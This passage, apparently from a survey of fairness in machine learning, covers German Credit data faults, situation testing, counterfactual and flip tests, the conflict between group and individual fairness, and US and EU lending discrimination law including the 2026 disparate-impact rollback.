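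Changing the other attributes instead of the labels worked less well. Even with balanced errors on the training data, a gap of about 0.09 to 0.11 remained, because the model had learned from altered attributes but was then applied to new people whose attributes were unaltered. Other corrections give some records more weight in training without changing labels or attributes.

Ceccon and colleagues deliberately added faults to the training data in seven datasets, including Adult, and left the test data unchanged. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group, changed some of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones, or made proxy attributes stronger or weaker. Removing people did less damage than much of the literature suggests. Combining false labels with strong proxies could do far more damage than removing people.

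This is partly because, as Liu and colleagues observed, a proxy attribute helps little in predicting favourable outcomes when they are evenly distributed between groups, so training does little to make a model rely on it. When the labels disadvantage one group, the proxy improves accuracy because it identifies the people with the worse labels. Training on false labels can therefore lead a model to use proxies to distinguish between groups. Simson and colleagues similarly found that the effect of all seven methods they tested varied with how well the other attributes predicted the protected one. Ceccon and colleagues' study counts the original labels as correct, which is a limitation because in Adult those labels already contain the gap of 0.20.

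These studies explain a model's discrimination after training, but they don't let anyone calculate it beforehand. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as an open problem. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they appear in US employment statistics. Matching those proportions in the training pictures is not enough, partly because of bias amplification, and no known training method reliably produces the desired result. The equation linking data and model scores does not solve the problem either, because it depends on the model's errors, which a developer can count only once the model exists.

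## German credit records: individual discrimination and its conflict with group parity

Most studies of the Adult census records compare women and men as groups. To find out whether a lender treated one woman worse than a similar man, an analyst has to compare individuals. Researchers have tested many ways of doing this on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loans that a regional bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. Lending also illustrates why scholars disagree about whether treating similar applicants alike conflicts with approving equal shares of each group.

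### A thousand loans from the 1970s

Each record has 20 attributes, including the borrower's savings, credit history, age, housing and time with the current employer, and the size, length and purpose of the loan. The label records whether the borrower kept to the contract, which 700 did and 300 did not. The bank had approved all of these borrowers, as *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) points out, so the dataset contains no refused applicants. The compilers also included a much larger share of bad loans than the bank had.

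The label describes repayment, so it can't show that loan officers were prejudiced. An analyst who wants to study refusals has to treat bad loans as refusals, or train a model on the records and see which applicants it refuses.

A worse fault for research on sex discrimination is that nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from the dataset. One attribute combines sex with marital status. In the original code table, which the software company SAS reproduces, code 2 stands for women who are divorced, separated or married, but according to the corrected documentation in UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), single men have the same code. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) follows the old table and counts 310 women, of whom 109 defaulted, and 690 men, of whom 191 defaulted. This gives a discrimination score of about −0.075, but an unknown number of the 310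 "women" are single men.

*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) states that all studies of these records treat sex as the protected attribute, but at least one, by Liu and colleagues, classes it as explanatory. Studies have continued to use the faulty field since the correction. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), for example, divides the borrowers into women and men. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* calls such experiments "noisy at best".

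Other faults do less damage. The old table reverses the codes for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. The reversal doesn't change a model's predictions, but anyone who uses the table to explain them will get the effect of being a foreign worker backwards. An unknown formula changed the loan amounts, keeping their order but not the distances between them. This is a problem for measuring similarity, because two borrowers with similar recorded amounts may have borrowed quite different sums.

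German Credit is therefore poor evidence about how banks treated women. It can still show how a method behaves, as long as "sex" in the results below is read as this mixed field.

### Situation testing

In situation testing, a method with a basis in law, an investigator compares the treatment of two similar people who differ in a protected attribute. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) adapted it to past decisions in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*. "k-NN" stands for k nearest neighbours, the k people whose records are most similar to a given person's. For a refused applicant from the protected group, the analyst finds the k nearest neighbours inside that group and the k nearest outside it, and calculates:

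difference = refusal rate of protected neighbours − refusal rate of comparison neighbours

Suppose a bank refuses a woman who rents her home and wants to borrow 3,000 marks for 24 months. To find her neighbours, the applicants most similar to her, the analyst needs a measure of distance between applicants. A simple one averages the differences in loan length, loan amount and housing. The analyst first divides the difference in months by 60 and the difference in marks by 15,000, which are the full ranges in this invented dataset. The difference in housing is 0 if it matches and 1 if it doesn't.

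| Other applicant | Months | Marks | Housing | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 30 | 3,750 | Rents | (0.10 + 0.05 + 0) / 3 = 0.05 |
| Man | 24 | 4,500 | Rents | (0 + 0.10 + 0) / 3 = 0.03 |
| Man | 24 | 3,000 | Owns | (0 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.33 |

By this measure, a tenant who wants a loan 50% larger is much more like her than a homeowner who wants the same loan. Someone who thinks housing matters less would give it a smaller weight and might find different neighbours.

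For k = 5, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, because the bank refused four of the five nearest women and one of the five nearest men. This suggests discrimination, but with only ten people it could be due to chance. If the five refusals fell at random, the women would receive at least four of them about 10% of the time. A larger k makes chance a less likely explanation but includes people who are less similar to the applicant. Luong and colleagues count a person as discriminated against only if the difference is significant.

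They train a classifier to distinguish the flagged records from the others, which yields a description of the circumstances in which discrimination occurs. They also change the decisions in the flagged records before training a later model, to prevent it from learning the discrimination.

This test can give a very different result from a group score, as the two hypothetical lenders described earlier show. The first lender had a discrimination score of zero, but the difference is 1 for every qualified person it refused, because it refused all similar people in the protected group and approved all similar people outside it. The second had a score of −0.6, but the difference is zero for everyone it refused, because it refused similar people in both groups.

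### Changing only the protected attribute

An analyst testing a trained model doesn't need to search for similar people, because the model can make predictions for hypothetical people as well as real ones. The analyst can easily generate counterfactual pairs instead. An attribute-flip test counts a pair as discriminatory if its two predictions differ, and reports the share of such pairs.

Random generation finds such pairs slowly, however. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that starts from real records and adjusts their permitted attributes to push the two predictions apart, then searches near the pairs it finds for more. On tabular data, it found about 25 times as many discriminatory pairs as earlier tools in the same time. Retraining on such pairs reduced discrimination by 57% on average. But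 because the tool deliberately searches for discriminatory pairs, the number it finds doesn't show how often the model would discriminate against real applicants.

The test also misses discrimination through proxy attributes, as the red car example showed. Suppose a model does not use sex as an input and rejects every applicant who has spent less than a year in their current job. If 40% of women and 10% of men fall below that limit, the model rejects women four times as often, yet its individual discrimination is 0%.

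Causal versions of the test try to change a person's protected status and everything that depends on it. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) start from a complainant and use a causal model to estimate what her other attributes would have been with a different protected status. They then compare her neighbours in her own group with her counterfactual self's neighbours in the other group.

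Suppose a woman has been in her job for one year, and a causal model estimates that she would have been in it for three years had she been a man. Ordinary situation testing compares women and men who have been in their jobs for about a year. If the bank refused four out of five in each group, the difference in refusal rates is zero. The causal version compares the same women with men who have been in their jobs for about three years. If the bank refused one in five of these men, the difference is 0.6.

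In both of Alvarez and Ruggieri's experiments, their method found more cases of discrimination than ordinary situation testing, even with a classifier that passed Kusner and colleagues' test of counterfactual fairness. A higher count doesn't prove that the method is more accurate, since nobody knows the true number of cases. The count also depends on the causal model. If the woman would have changed jobs last year whatever her sex, comparing her with men who have held their jobs for three years is unfair to the bank. Alvarez and Ruggieri extended the method from single to multidimensional discrimination in a 2025 journal version.

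### Removing records to reduce individual discrimination

Verma, Ernst and Just (2021), in *Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy*, conjectured that some training records are more biased than the rest and have more influence on a model's predictions. They used attribute-flip tests to decide which records to delete.

The paper explains the method with an invented bank that has made seven loan decisions. The bank approved both white applicants with high incomes but only one of the two Black applicants with high incomes, and it refused the three applicants with lower incomes. A model trained on these decisions gave the two people in a pair different answers in 181 of 700 generated pairs, or 26%. The method treats the less confident prediction in each of those 181 pairs as wrong. It then ranks the seven training records by how much each contributed to these predictions, as estimated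 by an influence function.

Verma and colleagues first deleted the record of the refused Black applicant with a high income and retrained the model. Only one of the 700 pairs still received different answers. Also deleting the next record, that of the Black applicant whom the bank had approved, raised the share of pairs with different answers to 16%. The method stops when further deletions no longer help, so it would delete only the first record. On real data, it deletes 1% of the records at a time.

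Verma and colleagues ran eight experiments on six datasets: Adult, German Credit, student exam results, criminal reoffending, credit card defaults and a small set of salaries. Adult and the reoffending data each appeared twice, with a different protected attribute or label. They compared seven alternatives:

- training on all records without any correction;
- removing the protected column;
- disparate impact removal, which alters the other attributes so that they reveal less about the group;
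- preferential sampling, which repeats some records and drops others;
- massaging, which changes some labels;
- learned fair representations, which replace each person's attributes with a description meant to hide the group;
- adversarial debiasing, which trains the model against a second one that tries to infer the group.

They trained neural networks with up to 240 settings for each method. The table shows the network with the least individual discrimination, first for German Credit and then averaged over all eight experiments. All figures are percentages, and the gap is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable predictions.

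| Method | German: pairs treated differently | German: accuracy | German: gap | Average: pairs treated differently | Average: accuracy | Average: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 6.2 | 75 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 81 | 21 |
| Protected column removed | 0 | 82 | 3.1 | 0 | 85 | 13 |
| Disparate impact removal | 3.8 | 74 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 76 | 22 |
| Preferential sampling | 0.01 | 73 | 14 | 0.15 | 77 | 11 |
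| Massaging | 0.08 | 75 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 82 | 11 |
| Fair representations | 0 | 62 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 72 | 3.7 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 8.1 | 76 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 81 | 6.6 |
| Biased records deleted | 0 | 81 | 9.8 | 0 | 87 | 13 |

Deleting records eliminated individual discrimination in all eight experiments and gave the highest average accuracy. Removing the protected column also reduces it to 0%, because the model then receives identical records for both members of a pair. On German Credit, this much simpler step gave slightly higher accuracy than deleting records.

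The accuracy figures also need careful reading, because Verma and colleagues measured accuracy after deleting from the test data every record that any of their 240 runs had rejected as biased. They argue that a model should not have to agree with unfair decisions. This is reasonable if the method identifies unfair decisions correctly, but relying on it assumes part of what the test is meant to show. The labels in German Credit also record whether borrowers repaid, not decisions about them. A borrower who missed a payment did so whether or not a model later treats women and men differently, so it is hard to see what makes that record biased.

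Passing the flip test doesn't guarantee parity, judging by the gaps between groups in the table. On German Credit, deleting records reduced individual discrimination from 6.2% to 0% but increased the gap from 1.6 to 9.8 points. On average over the eight experiments, the gap fell from 21 to 13 points, the same drop that removing the protected column produced.

In further experiments, Verma and colleagues counted people as similar if their numerical attributes were within 10% of each other. Removing the protected column no longer gave a perfect result. On German Credit, 1.9% of pairs still received different predictions, compared with 1.6% after deleting records and 6.4% with no correction. Some of these remaining differences are unrelated to sex, since a small change in income or loan size can also move an applicant across a threshold.

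### One changed label

A prediction can also be traced to the training labels it depends on. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) look for the smallest change in the training labels that would reverse the prediction for one person. A refused applicant could use such a result to argue that the refusal depended on a questionable record.

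Trying every combination of labels would take far too long on a large dataset, so Kim and colleagues rank the labels first. One ranking uses linear regression, for which the effect of each label on a prediction has an exact formula:

prediction = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

Here y₁ to yₙ are the training labels, and each z is the weight that a label has in this person's prediction. A neural network is not linear, so the weights only approximate each label's influence. The other ranking places training records higher if they activate the same parts of the network as this person's record. The method averages the two rankings, changes the label of the top-ranked record, retrains the network and checks the prediction.

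Kim and colleagues tested whether changing one training label in German Credit could reverse a person's prediction. They included only people whose prediction stayed the same in an attribute-flip test, and considered only training records that resembled the person in protected group and outcome. They tried every permitted label and found that changing one could reverse the prediction for 38 of 182 people. Their ranking found a suitable label for all 38. With the same number of attempts, choosing labels at random succeeded for 17 people, and choosing the records with the closest attributes succeeded for 15.

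All 182 people would count as fairly treated under a flip test, yet for 38 of them the prediction depended on whether one other borrower was labelled good or bad. These predictions are fragile, but that doesn't show that the other borrower's label was wrong. A prediction near the threshold may be just as sensitive to changes that have nothing to do with prejudice. Someone still has to examine the other borrower's record to find out whether the label was fair.

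### Scoring each person against similar people

Other recent measures give every individual a score. One from 2025 by Waller and colleagues, which Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, describe and extend, compares a person's prediction with the average prediction for the k nearest neighbours. Zhao and Ng give closer neighbours more weight:

inconsistency = |person's prediction − weighted average of neighbours' predictions|

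Suppose a model gives an applicant a 40% chance of approval. Three neighbours have chances of 70%, 60% and 60%, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their weighted average is 65%, so the applicant's inconsistency is 0.25. This score points to one person who has cause to complain, whereas a list of pairs that the model treats differently doesn't show which person in each pair does.

Zhao and Ng acknowledge that averages can hide differences. A person with a 50% chance scores zero if one neighbour has a 20% chance and another has 80%, despite being 30 percentage points away from both. Someone with no neighbours also scores zero. A person's score can also change if the analyst compares them with a different population, even when the person and the model stay the same.

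Zhao and Ng tested their measure on Adult and on records of criminal reoffending, among other datasets. Training a model to reduce their score also raised the model's average consistency on Waller and colleagues' measure, from 0.89 to 0.95 on Adult. But the two measures often flagged different individuals as treated inconsistently. Their rankings correlated only modestly on Adult and often hardly at all on the reoffending data. One reason is that Waller and colleagues use final yes-or-no predictions, while Zhao and Ng use probabilities.

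Neither formula contains the protected attribute. A high score shows that a model treats someone differently from similar people, but the difference may have arisen by chance during training. A model that refuses everyone in a poor neighbourhood is perfectly consistent there. Situation testing is narrower, since it counts only differences in treatment that coincide with membership of a protected group.

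### How equal approval rates split similar applicants

A lender can usually equalise approval rates by setting a separate threshold for each group. Suppose a model estimates the chance of repayment for 100 people in each of two groups.

| Estimated chance of repayment | Comparison group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 50 |

With a threshold of 0.7 for everyone, the lender approves 50% of the comparison group and 20% of the protected group, which gives a discrimination score of −0.3. Lowering the protected group's threshold to 0.6 raises its approval rate to 50% and brings the score to zero. But the lender now approves 30 protected-group applicants with a chance of 0.6 and refuses 20 comparison-group applicants with the same chance because of their group. In an attribute-flip test, the decision would change for all 50, a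 quarter of the 200 applicants, whereas it would change for none of the applicants under a single threshold.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues generalise this result. Suppose a model's predictions differ between groups, and a lender changes them as little as possible to make the groups equal. They argue that the adjustment has to depend on the group, so some people with identical predictions receive different outcomes. The distance between two such people is zero but the distance between their outcomes is not, which breaks Dwork and colleagues' condition however loosely it is set. They report similar conflicts when the lender makes the correction during training or accepts approximate parity.

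A rule that ignores the group can produce parity. In the example, a lender could approve 60% of each group by accepting everyone with a chance of 0.8 or 0.5 and refusing everyone else. This would treat people with the same score alike, but it would approve applicants who are likely to default ahead of better ones. If a higher score may never reduce someone's chance of approval, the only rule that ignores the group and gives these two groups equal approval rates is to give every applicant the same chance. Any lender that wants to use the scores sensibly therefore faces the conflict.

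Dwork and colleagues recognised this conflict when they proposed their definition of individual fairness. In their scheme, a lender chooses the rule that minimises its expected loss, while the similarity measure limits how differently the rule can treat any two people. This is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. For cases where the groups are too far apart for such a rule to produce parity, Dwork and colleagues propose "fair affirmative action", which requires parity and gives up some individual fairness to achieve it, but keeps the treatment of similar people as close as parity allows.

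### Whether the conflict is one of principle

The table of repayment chances can support the opposite conclusion if its estimates are wrong. Suppose the records understate the protected group's chance of repayment by 0.1. Members with an estimate of 0.6 then have a true chance of 0.7, the same as the comparison applicants whom the lender approves. Separate thresholds now treat equally reliable people alike, and a single threshold discriminates against 30 individuals. The decisions and approval rates are the same under either assumption about the records.

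Friedler and colleagues' two views of data correspond to these two cases. "What you see is what you get" supports a single threshold, and "we're all equal" supports equal rates. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) likewise links statistical parity (equal rates of favourable outcomes) to the assumption that the groups are equal. The proof of incompatibility is valid, but it uses the recorded scores to measure similarity.

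Binns argues on this basis that group and individual fairness are different ways of expressing the same moral concerns. He imagines an employer correcting a model that favours men for interviews. A rejected man then complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. A formal measure alone can't settle his complaint. If the recorded qualifications understate what the women can do, they were better candidates than they looked. If the qualifications are accurate and the women had fair chances to acquire them, the man has a stronger case. On this account, the measures conflict when people apply both without asking what caused the disparity, and they rarely disagree when both are appropriate.

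Binns also questions how individual the individual measures are. Some legal philosophers hold that each person deserves to be judged on their own case. A model can't do this, because it treats people with the same recorded attributes alike, even if their circumstances differ in ways nobody recorded. In this respect, individual fairness is group fairness with very small groups. Situation testing supports his point, since it compares refusal rates between two small groups of neighbours.

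Ordinary group tests can also miss discrimination against smaller subgroups. A lender might approve women and men at equal rates, and Black and white people at equal rates, while refusing most Black women. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. Testing every combination of attributes is impractical because there are so many, and the smallest groups contain too few people for reliable results.

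Repayment records can help to decide which assumption is correct. If protected applicants with an estimated chance of 0.6 repay 70% of the time, the estimates are too low for them, and the lender can correct the scores instead of arguing about thresholds. This works only if the lender has approved such applicants in the past. Repayment records also do not resolve the hardest case, in which the estimates are accurate and one group repays less often because employers underpay it. Binns would ask whether the lender is the right party to make up for this. If it is, equal approval rates are justified, even though applicants who are equally likely to repay receive different decisions. His argument shows that the two aims can rest on one principle, but a comparison applicant with a chance of 0.6 still bears part of the burden.

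*On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) describes the same choice using two kinds of similarity. People are similar in the absolute sense if they hold similar positions among all applicants, and in the relative sense if they do so within their own groups. In the example, separate thresholds approve the top half of each group, so they treat people alike in the relative sense. Choosing relative similarity removes the conflict by definition, so that choice needs its own justification, such as evidence that the groups' scores are not comparable.

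### Who decides which applicants are similar

Dwork and colleagues distrust the companies that make lending decisions, so in their scheme a separate, trusted party holds the data and enforces the similarity measure, which the lender doesn't choose. The lender can still pursue its own interests within those limits. Using the same measure of creditworthiness, one lender might seek customers with good credit while another might design a product for people with poor credit.

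Few regulators have supplied such a measure, and Binns thinks this has held back the practical use of individual fairness. Researchers have proposed several substitutes, such as asking a panel of ethics experts to compare pairs of candidates and inferring a measure from their answers. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) reduces the work by using a small random sample of distances, but it guarantees similar treatment only for similar subpopulations, not for every pair of individuals.

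Another substitute is to learn the similarity measure from data. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns how much weight to give each attribute when calculating the distance between two people. This avoids arbitrary choices such as giving housing the same weight as the size of the loan. But if past lenders relied on a proxy for race, fitting the measure to their decisions can give that proxy a large weight, so that people of different races are rated as dissimilar.

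An attribute that reflects earlier discrimination can distort a hand-made measure in the same way. Suppose the analyst adds credit history to the three attributes in the example of the refused woman, with equal weight, and that banks used to refuse loans to people like her. She has no credit history, while an equally reliable man has a good one. This difference alone puts them 0.25 apart, so Dwork and colleagues' condition allows a lender to give him a 75% chance of approval and her a 50% chance. In situation testing, he may no longer be among her neighbours, and the analyst would then compare her with men who also have no credit history. If the bank refuses most of those men, the test finds no discrimination. Leaving credit history out would make the two applicants similar again, but the measure would no longer distinguish people who repaid earlier loans from people who defaulted on them.

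## Lending law: how protected attributes are chosen and recorded

Every test described so far requires someone to choose a protected attribute. For loans, legislatures make most of that choice and also decide whether lenders may record the attribute. US law requires lenders to record race and sex for mortgages but forbids them to ask about either for most other loans, so two datasets from the same bank can allow very different tests.

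### Which attributes US credit law protects

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, the main US law against discrimination in lending, at first covered only sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin and age (provided the applicant is legally able to sign a contract). It also protected people with income from public assistance and people who have in good faith used their rights under consumer credit law, such as their rights against improper debt collection. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, now writes the detailed rules, called Regulation B. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which amends those rules, recounts this history.

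In 1976, Congress added race to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's list of protected attributes, which extended the Act to gaps between Black and white applicants even though the loan records had not changed. The Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, has a different list. It includes disability and family status but not age or marital status, so an analyst checking home loans has to consider the attributes on both lists.

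The credit law lists age as a protected attribute but lets a lender use it in a scoring system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound", as long as the system does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. The law therefore partly accepts age as an explanatory attribute. A lawful model could fail an attribute-flip test for age, because changing an applicant's age from 25 to 45 might change the decision.

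### Mortgages and other loans

Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, many mortgage lenders have to report each applicant's race, ethnicity, sex and age, and the lending decision. If someone applies in person and declines to answer, the lender has to fill in race, ethnicity and sex from the person's appearance or surname. The race column therefore contains both applicants' own answers and loan officers' guesses.

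Anyone can calculate a discrimination score from these records, but explaining it takes more information. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Tootell and colleagues, 1996) examines applications from 1990, when lenders rejected about 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white ones. The mandatory data contained no credit histories, so the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected them from lenders, along with debts and other details. Comparing applicants who were alike in these respects reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to about 8.

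For most other credit, such as car loans and credit cards, Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. A loan officer who reads an application without these details has less opportunity to discriminate directly. But nobody can calculate a discrimination score for race from the resulting dataset, and a model trained on it passes any attribute-flip test for race, even if it uses proxies for race.

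A 2010 law requires lenders to collect data on small-business loan applications, including the race and sex of the owners. Records for these loans are therefore due to become more like those for mortgages, but the CFPB has given lenders until January 2028 to comply with its current rule.

Neither kind of dataset includes people who never applied. The CFPB gives the example of a sign outside a lender's office that offers credit only to people under 65. Older people who read it and walk away leave no record, so the lender's approval rates might look equal. Regulation B has long prohibited lenders from discouraging applicants like this. According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), it also stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when they placed branches or advertised. The 2026 amendments limit the prohibition to words and images that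 express an intention to discriminate. A lender with no branches in Black neighbourhoods could receive few applications from Black people and approve them at the same rate as other applications.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

When a dataset has no race column, analysts often estimate one. Elliott, Morrison and colleagues (2009) developed the usual method in *Using the Census Bureau's surname list to improve estimates of race/ethnicity and associated disparities*. The census shows how people with a given surname divide among racial groups, and what share of each group lives in a given neighbourhood. The method combines the two:

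P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / sum of the same product over all races

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood contains 3% of the region's Black residents and 1% of its white residents. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 for Black and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for white, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.006), or 67%. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. This assumption fails if, for example, white families with Italian surnames cluster in a few districts.

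An analyst can then assign each person to the more likely group, or count this applicant as 67% of a Black applicant and 33% of a white one. Either choice can distort the measured gap. In a hypothetical example, two districts have 1,000 applicants each. Applicants are 80% Black and 20% white in the east, and 20% Black and 80% white in the west. Surnames add no information, so the estimates of race depend only on the district.

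| How the lender decides | True score | Score after assigning people to the likelier group | Score after counting people by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 40% in the east and 70% in the west, whatever their race | −0.18 | −0.30 | −0.18 |
| Approves 40% of Black and 70% of white applicants in both districts | −0.30 | −0.18 | −0.11 |

Counting by probability gives the right answer for the lender that judges by district, because race makes no difference there once the district is known. But it misses nearly two-thirds of the gap for the lender that judges by race, which is the most direct kind of discrimination. That lender approves 46% of applicants in the east and 64% in the west. The analyst doesn't know the race of individual applicants within each district, so these averages hide the difference in approval rates between races.

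Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) analysed these errors in *Fairness Under Unawareness* and measured them on mortgage applications that recorded applicants' race. Assigning each person to a single group when their probability of belonging to it passed a cut-off generally exaggerated the gap between groups, by an amount that depended strongly on the cut-off. Counting each person partly in every group, in proportion to those probabilities, tended to understate the gap.

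Estimates of this kind are of little use for testing individual discrimination, because situation testing requires knowing who belongs to the protected group, and a 67% probability of membership leaves that uncertain.

### Two legal tests

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means that a neutral rule burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. Disparate treatment is closer to individual discrimination. If a lender refuses a woman and approves a man with the same file, the two decisions are evidence of disparate treatment. A disparate impact claim usually begins with a difference in outcome rates between groups, so it is closer to group discrimination.

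The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The employer's diploma requirement and written tests excluded more Black than white workers and had no proven connection to the job. Until 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B applied the same idea to credit. A practice with a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group could be unlawful, whatever the lender intended, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means with a less disparate effect.

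The commentary's example was a minimum income for an overdraft. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women meet it, giving a score of −0.20. An analyst who accepts income as an explanatory attribute would set the adjusted score to zero and stop there. A court would ask whether income predicts repayment of this kind of credit, and then whether another rule would predict it as well. If a rule based on income after existing debts does so and approves 58% of men and 50% of women, the lender has no good reason to keep the minimum income rule.

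*FairRF* (d'Alosio and Moussa, 2026) describes a program that can look for such alternatives. It trains many versions of a random forest with different settings and altered training data, then keeps the versions that no other version beats on both accuracy and the gap between groups. A lender could choose among them, and a claimant could point to one that the lender overlooked.

The legal tests only partly match the distinction between group and individual discrimination. A bank officer who decides loans by tossing a coin treats similar people differently, but this is not disparate treatment because the decision does not depend on a protected attribute. A lender that picks certain postcodes in order to exclude Black applicants passes an attribute-flip test, but its intent makes this disparate treatment. Courts also accept statistics about groups as evidence of disparate treatment, so a case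 about individuals can be made without matched pairs.

Correcting a gap between groups can also create a legal problem. Separate thresholds, like those in the earlier lending example, treat people with the same score differently because of their group. US credit law has a limited exception for special purpose credit programmes, which serve people who would otherwise probably not get credit or would get it on worse terms. These programmes resemble the "fair affirmative action" that Dwork and colleagues propose. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the amended rules stop for-profit lenders from using certain protected attributes to decide who qualifies.

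### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, an executive order made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB proposed removing this liability from Regulation B that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It published the final rule unchanged on 22 April 2026. The Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces credit law, stopped bringing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

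The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. It recognises only disparate treatment, which includes using neutral criteria as proxies if someone designed or applied them intending to help or harm people because of a protected attribute. The Act has not changed, and courts ultimately decide what it means. The Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court interpreted it in 2015, still allows disparate-impact claims about home loans, as do some state laws.

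Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington in May. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit on 29 October.

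Much of the dispute is about the wording of the Act. The CFPB points out that employment law bans acts that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and that the Fair Housing Act bans making a home "otherwise" unavailable, both of which describe effects. The Act only forbids a lender to discriminate "on the basis of" a listed attribute, which the CFPB takes to mean intentional discrimination.

The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) replies that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, and that a 1976 Senate report cited *Griggs* as a model for the credit law. Congress also rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination. The CFPB gives this legislative history less weight than the law's text.

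The 2015 housing decision complicates the CFPB's argument, because the Supreme Court applied disparate impact to a section of the Fair Housing Act that has no wording about effects. The CFPB answers that the same section exempts property appraisers, that this exemption would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination, and that the credit law has no such exemption. The Court has never ruled on whether the credit law allows disparate-impact claims. The few appeals courts that have allowed them, or assumed they were possible, said little about the credit law's text.

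The CFPB worries that lenders who fear liability will examine the racial results of their policies and change those policies because of race, which it thinks may be unconstitutional. It adds that the old rule burdened developers of AI models that might widen access to credit. Opponents reply that intent is very hard to prove, especially when a model makes the decision, and that models can "bake in" past discrimination from their data.

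The opponents' point about proof is strong for trained models, because a model can come to rely on a postcode without anyone at the bank intending or noticing it. The CFPB's concern is more persuasive against separate thresholds than against the search for a better model. A lender can compare the racial results of several models during development, choose one, and apply it to every applicant without using race. The main disagreement is over whether that choice is made "because of race".

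The new rule also makes it less clear what lenders may measure. Some asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own decisions, as other laws may still require. The agency declined, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws. Two of the organisations suing in Washington are companies that do these checks, and they say they have already lost work as lenders respond to the rule.

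### Open and closed lists in the European Union

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, religion, disability, age and about a dozen others, including property and social origin. The words "such as" leave this list open, but the directives that set detailed rules for employers and businesses have closed lists. They prohibit discrimination based on sex and on racial or ethnic origin in both employment and the sale of goods and services. They prohibit discrimination based on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only in employment.

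For loans, this left a large gap between the Charter and the directives. A consumer credit directive adopted in 2023, which applies from 20 November 2026, refers to all the grounds in Article 21, though lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them. An EU analyst testing consumer loans now has a much longer list of attributes to consider than one working from the US Act, and the list is open-ended.

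The EU directives also explicitly prohibit indirect discrimination. A rule that disadvantages a protected group is unlawful unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, and the claimant need not prove intention. In the *CHEZ* case of 2015, a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a district where mostly Roma people lived, and at a normal height elsewhere. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma complained, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the race directive protected her too. Comparing her with her Roma neighbours would not have shown the discrimination, because their meters were just as high.

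European law makes it harder to find discrimination in lending data. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data about racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. This prohibition does not cover sex or age, so a lender can usually test for a gap between women and men but not between ethnic groups.

The AI Act of 2024 adds an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, use the special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They have to show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They also have to restrict access to the special-category data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to AI systems outside the high-risk class and to organisations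 that use systems built by others. Even with the exception, a bank that has never recorded ethnicity still has to ask its customers or estimate it, with the errors described above.

### Fairness measures that preserve existing inequality

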